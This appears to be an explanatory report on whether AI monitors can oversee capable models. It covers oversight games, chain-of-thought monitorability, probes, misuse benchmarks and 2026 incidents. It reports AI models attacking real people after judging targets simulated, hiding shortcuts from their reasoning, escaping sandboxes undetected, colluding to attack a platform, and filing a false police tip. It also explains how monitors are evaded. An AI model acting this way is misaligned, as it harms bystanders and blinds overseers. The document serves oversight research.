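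A model can also be wrong about being in a simulation. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of its hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

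Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of testing explains the improvement. Repeating the test can't settle the disagreement if the newer models recognise that they are being tested.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that will do harm whenever it believes the victims aren't real is safe only if it judges correctly who is real, and Mythos 5 got that wrong. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, since the model may be behaving well only because it suspects one.

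A developer can check how much the suspicion matters by comparing a model's conduct in tests with its conduct in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI has started to track the difference. Because the comparison requires real use, it comes too late to inform the decision to deploy a model for the first time. Limited use inside the company would provide some of the evidence earlier, but only if the company monitors the model closely enough to see what it does.

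## Can AI monitors watch models as capable as themselves?

A company trying out a new model internally depends on a monitor to see what the model is doing. The hardest behavior to catch is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. A scheming model is less likely to be caught if its work looks ordinary, and a more capable model is better at making it look that way.

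### What scheming would look like in a log

Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up its software tests. The agent runs 300 commands in two hours, and one of them turns off a check on who can copy the company's files. A careless agent might do this because the check was slow, while a scheming agent might do it to copy the files later. The command would be the same in both logs, so a monitor that reads only actions can identify it as risky but can't determine why the agent ran it.

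The agent's chain of thought may explain the command. One agent might have written that the check adds 40 seconds to every test, and another that nobody looks at this setting. A developer can also record the model's internal activity, the numbers its network computes before it produces each word, which may reveal an intention the model never writes down. When several agents work together, their messages to one another are also evidence, and UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists them alongside the other three kinds of evidence.

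UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from all this evidence, what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability depends on the model as well as the monitor, so the same monitor can do well with one model and badly with its successor.

A weaker model monitoring a very capable agent may not understand what it reads. If the agent rewrites an encryption routine and leaves a subtle hole in it, a monitor that couldn't have written the routine probably won't notice it. An equally capable monitor might, but the obvious candidate is the same model or a close relative, which may make the same mistakes or even hide the agent's misconduct.

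The attack on real people during UK AISI's July test illustrates the second problem. Claude Mythos 5 had reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies and warned that such justifications could make monitoring harder. A monitor with the same tendency might accept the justification.

A monitor weaker than the agent it watches still has some advantages. It can spend more time on a command than the agent did, it can have information that the agent lacks, and it only has to recognise a bad action, not do the agent's job. How large a difference in ability these advantages can make up for is an open question.

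### Four games between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this by having 14 language models play games in which an opponent tries to get something past an overseer. They rated the players with Elo, the rating system from chess. If the overseer's rating is $E_O$ and the opponent's is $E_P$, the overseer's chance of winning is

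$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_P-E_O)/400}}$$

An overseer wins half its games against an equally rated opponent, 91% if it is 400 Elo points ahead, and 9% if it is 400 points behind.

Every model received two ratings in each game, one as overseer and one as opponent, which the researchers chose to fit the actual results as closely as possible. For general ability they used the models' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They then looked at how a model's rating in a game, $E$, rises with its general rating, $g$, and proposed this curve:

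$$E(g)=\begin{cases}E_{\text{low}} & g\le g_1\\ E_{\text{low}}+\alpha(g-g_1) & g_1<g<g_2\\ E_{\text{high}} & g\ge g_2\end{cases}$$

A model with general ability below $g_1$ is too weak to play at all, and one above $g_2$ already plays as well as possible. Between those levels, each extra point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points in the game. Models roughly followed this pattern in a simple counting game, where they stopped improving once they had found the winning strategy. For the oversight games, Engels and colleagues used only the parts of the curve that the data supported.

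| Game | The overseer's task | When overseers are more capable | When opponents are more capable | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden killer among the players | Overseers win more | Opponents win more, but gain less | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseers win more | Little change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Overseers gain slightly | Opponents win clearly more | 10.0% |
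| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Overseers win more | Little change | 9.4% |

The debate figure of 51.7% is much higher than the others but barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing, so oversight almost entirely failed in debate.

The last column assumes the best available chain of overseers rather than a single one. In a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so their chances multiply. Suppose an overseer has a 200-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, but has to oversee a model that is 500 points more capable. If each point of general ability is worth one point in the game, the overseer is 300 points behind and wins 15% of the time. With one intermediate model halfway, each overseer is only 50 points behind and wins 43% of the time, so the chance that both win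 is 18%. A third stage lowers the total to 16%. When the opponent has the advantage at equal ability, Engels and colleagues find that a chain seems to be no better than one overseer.

#### How far games stand in for real work

The percentages are extrapolations. The best and worst of the 14 models were only 274 points apart on Chatbot Arena, so Engels and colleagues had to assume that the fitted lines continue to a 400-point gap. The strongest model was the version of GPT-4o available in early 2025, which is far behind current models.

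The games also differ from real monitoring in ways that could make monitoring look easier or harder than it is. In Backdoor Code, the overseer wins by flagging a program that contains a backdoor and isn't penalized for flagging programs without one, whereas a real monitor that flagged everything would be useless. But the overseer sees only a single program with the comments removed, while a company's monitor may see the agent's whole session and its reasoning. Engels and colleagues add that the backdoors were often obvious to people, that the models misbehaved only because their instructions told them to, and that simulating an escape is very different from actually escaping.

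The slopes may be more informative than the percentages. If both sides improve while the gap stays the same, the overseer's chances rise in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, because overseers gain more from extra ability than opponents do. The overseer's chances fall in Backdoor Code, the closest of the four games to watching a coding agent.

Even that result is less worrying than it looks, because the more capable opponents did better by writing more backdoors that worked. A working backdoor was no more likely to get past the overseer if a stronger model had written it.

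### Reading a stronger model's reasoning

A monitor can understand a plan to cheat without understanding the task. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a weaker model read a stronger model's chain of thought and caught it cheating on programming tasks. *Monitoring Monitorability* cites the work as evidence that such monitoring is useful in practice.

Monitorability is central to OpenAI's safety cases, the written arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) acknowledges that the company has so far relied on the chain of thought for monitorability. But a model can keep a plan out of its chain of thought, either by working the plan out internally without writing anything or by controlling what it writes and leaving the plan out.

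#### Penalising the thought

If a monitor can read a model's intention to cheat, a developer may want to penalise the model for that intention during training. When Baker and colleagues tried this, the model learned to cheat without stating its intention.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a successful answer earns a reward of 1, that honest work succeeds with probability $h$ and cheating with probability $c$, and that a model which mentions cheating has a probability $q$ of incurring a penalty $k$. The average rewards are

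| Conduct | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest work | $h$ |
| Cheating and mentioning it | $c-qk$ |
| Cheating silently | $c$ |

A large enough penalty makes honest work earn a higher reward than open cheating. But silent cheating still earns a higher reward than honest work whenever $c$ is greater than $h$, however large the penalty is. Training can only reinforce what a model tries, so a model that never tries silent cheating might become honest. The calculation also assumes that the model can cheat just as well without writing out its plan, which is more realistic for some tasks than for others.

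*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which this happened by accident. In a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from the accompanying safety report. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

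If the 26% rise reflects a similar rise in actual shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, the numbers were roughly:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The number of shortcuts the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, but the number it did mention fell by only about a tenth, while its use of telltale words fell far more. The model seems to have become less explicit about many of its shortcuts without hiding them completely. A search for suspicious words would therefore miss many more shortcuts than a monitor that follows the meaning.

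The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, and the model in that run kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The case also shows how easily a developer can accidentally damage a monitor, since nobody at Google had set out to train the model's reasoning this way. Google cites this case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

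### What is getting harder to monitor

Ordinary progress can make a model's reasoning less informative even if developers don't penalise that reasoning. Drawing on the literature and interviews with 25 experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues concluded in *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026) that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers act. They identified more than twenty ways this could happen, but found that existing methods largely worked well on the models of the time.

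The experts disagreed about how serious the loss would be. They disagreed about whether developers will switch to models that reason in their internal state instead of in text, which would remove the chain of thought altogether, and whether watching and blocking actions would then be enough to prevent harm. A developer who believes it would be enough can tolerate unreadable reasoning, but otherwise needs strong evidence beforehand that the model has no harmful aims. The experts also disagreed about whether training a model to be honest about its reasoning would still work in situations it hadn't been trained on.

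By December, Taylor and colleagues had test results showing that some of the properties they tracked were weakening faster than they had expected. One test measures the hardest mathematics problems a model can solve without writing out any steps, rated by how long a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网科技, the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that take a student about 40 minutes. A plan to disable a check and copy some files is probably simpler than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a model like Astra may not need to write such a plan down. The test doesn't show that it would leave the plan out when free to write.

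In another test, researchers told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty doing it consistently over tens of thousands of words, which is somewhat reassuring for long tasks. Because the models were explicitly instructed, the results don't show how often models hide their reasoning on their own.

In earlier tests, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought, and got worse at it with more training after the base-model stage and with longer thinking time. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that this control can increase with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and with training on text written by other models. Base models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down. OpenAI calls chain-of-thought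 control and unwritten reasoning imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expects the two together to make models harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

People may not notice such a change when it happens. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over its chain of thought, but Cheng points out that the benchmark for measuring this control didn't exist when the model came out.

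#### What the 45% figure measures

UK AISI also had models try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the least secure sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which UK AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, reached 32%.

This figure is the share of attempts in which the model escapes and the monitor raises no alarm. It can therefore rise because models get better at escaping, even if the monitor's miss rate stays the same. If a monitor misses 75% of successful escapes, the figure is 15% for a model that escapes in 20% of its attempts and 45% for one that escapes in 60%. The Backdoor Code game had the same ambiguity, and there the whole change came from the opponents' ability to do harm.

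The remedy depends on whether models are getting better at escaping, in which case a stronger sandbox would help, or at hiding their escapes, in which case a better monitor would. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. This suggests that a more secure sandbox would also help the monitor, because the model would have to do more to escape, leaving more for the monitor to detect.

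The 45% also excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. It escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. UK AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, so the versions customers use should be even less willing to try. A monitor that could also read the model's reasoning might have caught more. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

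### Which monitors raise the alarm in time?

Most tests measure whether a monitor flags a bad session at all. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) also tested whether the alarm came at a useful moment. It compared 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 agent transcripts. In some harmful transcripts, a user led the agent to a harmful goal through a series of innocent-looking requests. In others, a malicious instruction reached the agent through a tool, for example in an email it opened.

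For each harmful transcript, the researchers marked a window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would be too early, because the agent had done nothing wrong yet, and one at message 71 would be too late to stop the data from being sent. The typical window was 10 messages long for goals that a user had split up, but only 2 for instructions that arrived through a tool.

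The monitors' performance depended heavily on what they judged. Those that judged the agent's actions had AUROCs of 0.95 on the split-up goals and 0.99 on the malicious instructions. Those that judged the content of the conversation scored only 0.52 on the malicious instructions, which is close to guessing. The test's design partly explains this low score. The innocent transcripts contain the same malicious instructions as the harmful ones, but the agent ignores them, so a monitor that reads only what users and tools send to the agent has almost no way to tell the two apart.

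Even the good monitors all did poorly at raising the alarm within the window when a user had split up the goal, although they were usually right about whether the whole transcript was harmful. They would work well for a company that reviews sessions at the end of the day, but not for one that wants to stop an agent before it does harm.

Checking during the session also makes false alarms harder to avoid, because the monitor has more chances to raise one. The benchmark allows a monitor to flag up to 10% of innocent transcripts. If a monitor checks each of 70 messages and its errors are independent, staying within that limit requires a false positive rate of at most about 0.15% per message.

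These results come from conditions that favoured the monitors. One fairly small open model, Gemma 4 26B, produced all the agents' responses, and the agents had no aims of their own to conceal. A monitor's score also depends heavily on who prepares the test. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes a UK AISI study in which one monitor's miss rate ranged from under 1% to over 20%, depending on how the researchers made the test cases.

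### Monitoring what the model doesn't write

If models increasingly reason without writing, a monitor could read their internal activity instead. The simplest kind is a small classifier known as a probe. Researchers collect examples of a model behaving honestly and deceptively, and record the list of numbers $a$ that one part of its network computes each time. They then find weights $w$ that make the weighted sum

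$$w\cdot a = w_1a_1+w_2a_2+\cdots$$

high for the deceptive examples and low for the honest ones. From then on, the probe gives every new action a score, which needs a threshold like any other checker's.

A probe avoids the first half of the dilemma because it only has to detect that the model's internal activity resembles its activity when deceiving someone, which doesn't require understanding the encryption routine. But the probe depends on the examples used to train it. Developers have few confirmed cases of a model scheming on its own, so they may have to use lies that a model told under instruction, and a real scheme might look different inside the network. Developers also have to refit the probe for each new model, because the new network computes different numbers.

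Anthropic is also working on tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text, which could reveal thoughts that nobody had prepared examples of. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the company's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and now concentrates on safety work that can help within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these translation tools in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

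One difficulty is that nobody has a correct translation to compare the tool's output with. A fluent sentence about what the model was thinking may be partly made up. Researchers can at least test the tool on models with planted aims, as they do with auditing agents.

One reason Lindsey gives for the urgency is that the chain of thought is becoming a weaker monitoring tool. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* predicts that within a year the chain of thought will very probably be unable to do the job OpenAI now gives it, and argues that no backup plan looks promising. The claim about backup plans goes somewhat too far, since OpenAI's sequence of checks includes measurements of internal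 activity, but neither company has shown that such measurements could replace readable reasoning.

Developers could ruin internal monitors the same way they can ruin chain-of-thought monitors, by training against them. If a company penalised a model whenever a probe detected deception, the model could become more honest, or it could learn to deceive in ways the probe doesn't recognise. The calculation for silent cheating applies here too. A company that wants to keep relying on a probe would do better to leave it out of training.

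### What monitoring caught in 2026

An alarm prevents harm only if it stops the agent in time, so the incidents of 2026 tested more than a monitor's accuracy. In the July test, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. The testers had given it internet access, which was their standard practice at the time. Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off, so the incident isn't evidence about them, but it does show that the oversight of the test failed to contain the model.

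In this case, the model's reasoning openly justified the attack, which helped investigators afterwards. It would have helped a monitor at the time only if the monitor had questioned the claim that the targets were simulated, for instance by checking whether the addresses belonged to the test network.

In another UK AISI test, the testers accidentally made a hacking task impossible to solve. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to reach the test's own infrastructure, which triggered an alert from UK AISI's ordinary security system. No damage was done. UK AISI also has an AI monitor for cheating, but treats its counts as lower bounds because it may miss some cases.

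In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR had estimated that OpenAI's monitoring covered 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic around that time. If the gaps had been random, even the lower figure would have covered about 525 of the 700 attackers. Incomplete coverage could therefore explain the failure to prevent the attack only if the gaps happened to include this test. Otherwise, the monitor missed the attack, or its alarm didn't lead to action soon enough.

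Anthropic's incidents show how long detection can take. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published in October, describes actions that Claude took on real websites. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police, who had marked the tip as spam, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, according to press reports. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts for cases of models reaching the open internet also covered past records, so it could only find incidents after they had happened.

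Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the companies responded to the summer's incidents by locking down their systems, while their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with the models' abilities. The incidents only partly support this. In the July test and the police case, the harmful actions were plain enough once somebody looked, so faster checks and wider coverage might have stopped them even with a monitor much weaker than the agent.

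But these are only the cases somebody found, so they are better evidence about delay than about how often monitors miss a well-hidden scheme. An agent that runs a command every ten seconds will run 360 more in the hour before someone reads an alarm. The company can usually reverse a bad code change after that hour, but it can't take back an email or a copied file. Actions like those need to be checked before they happen, even if that slows the agent down.
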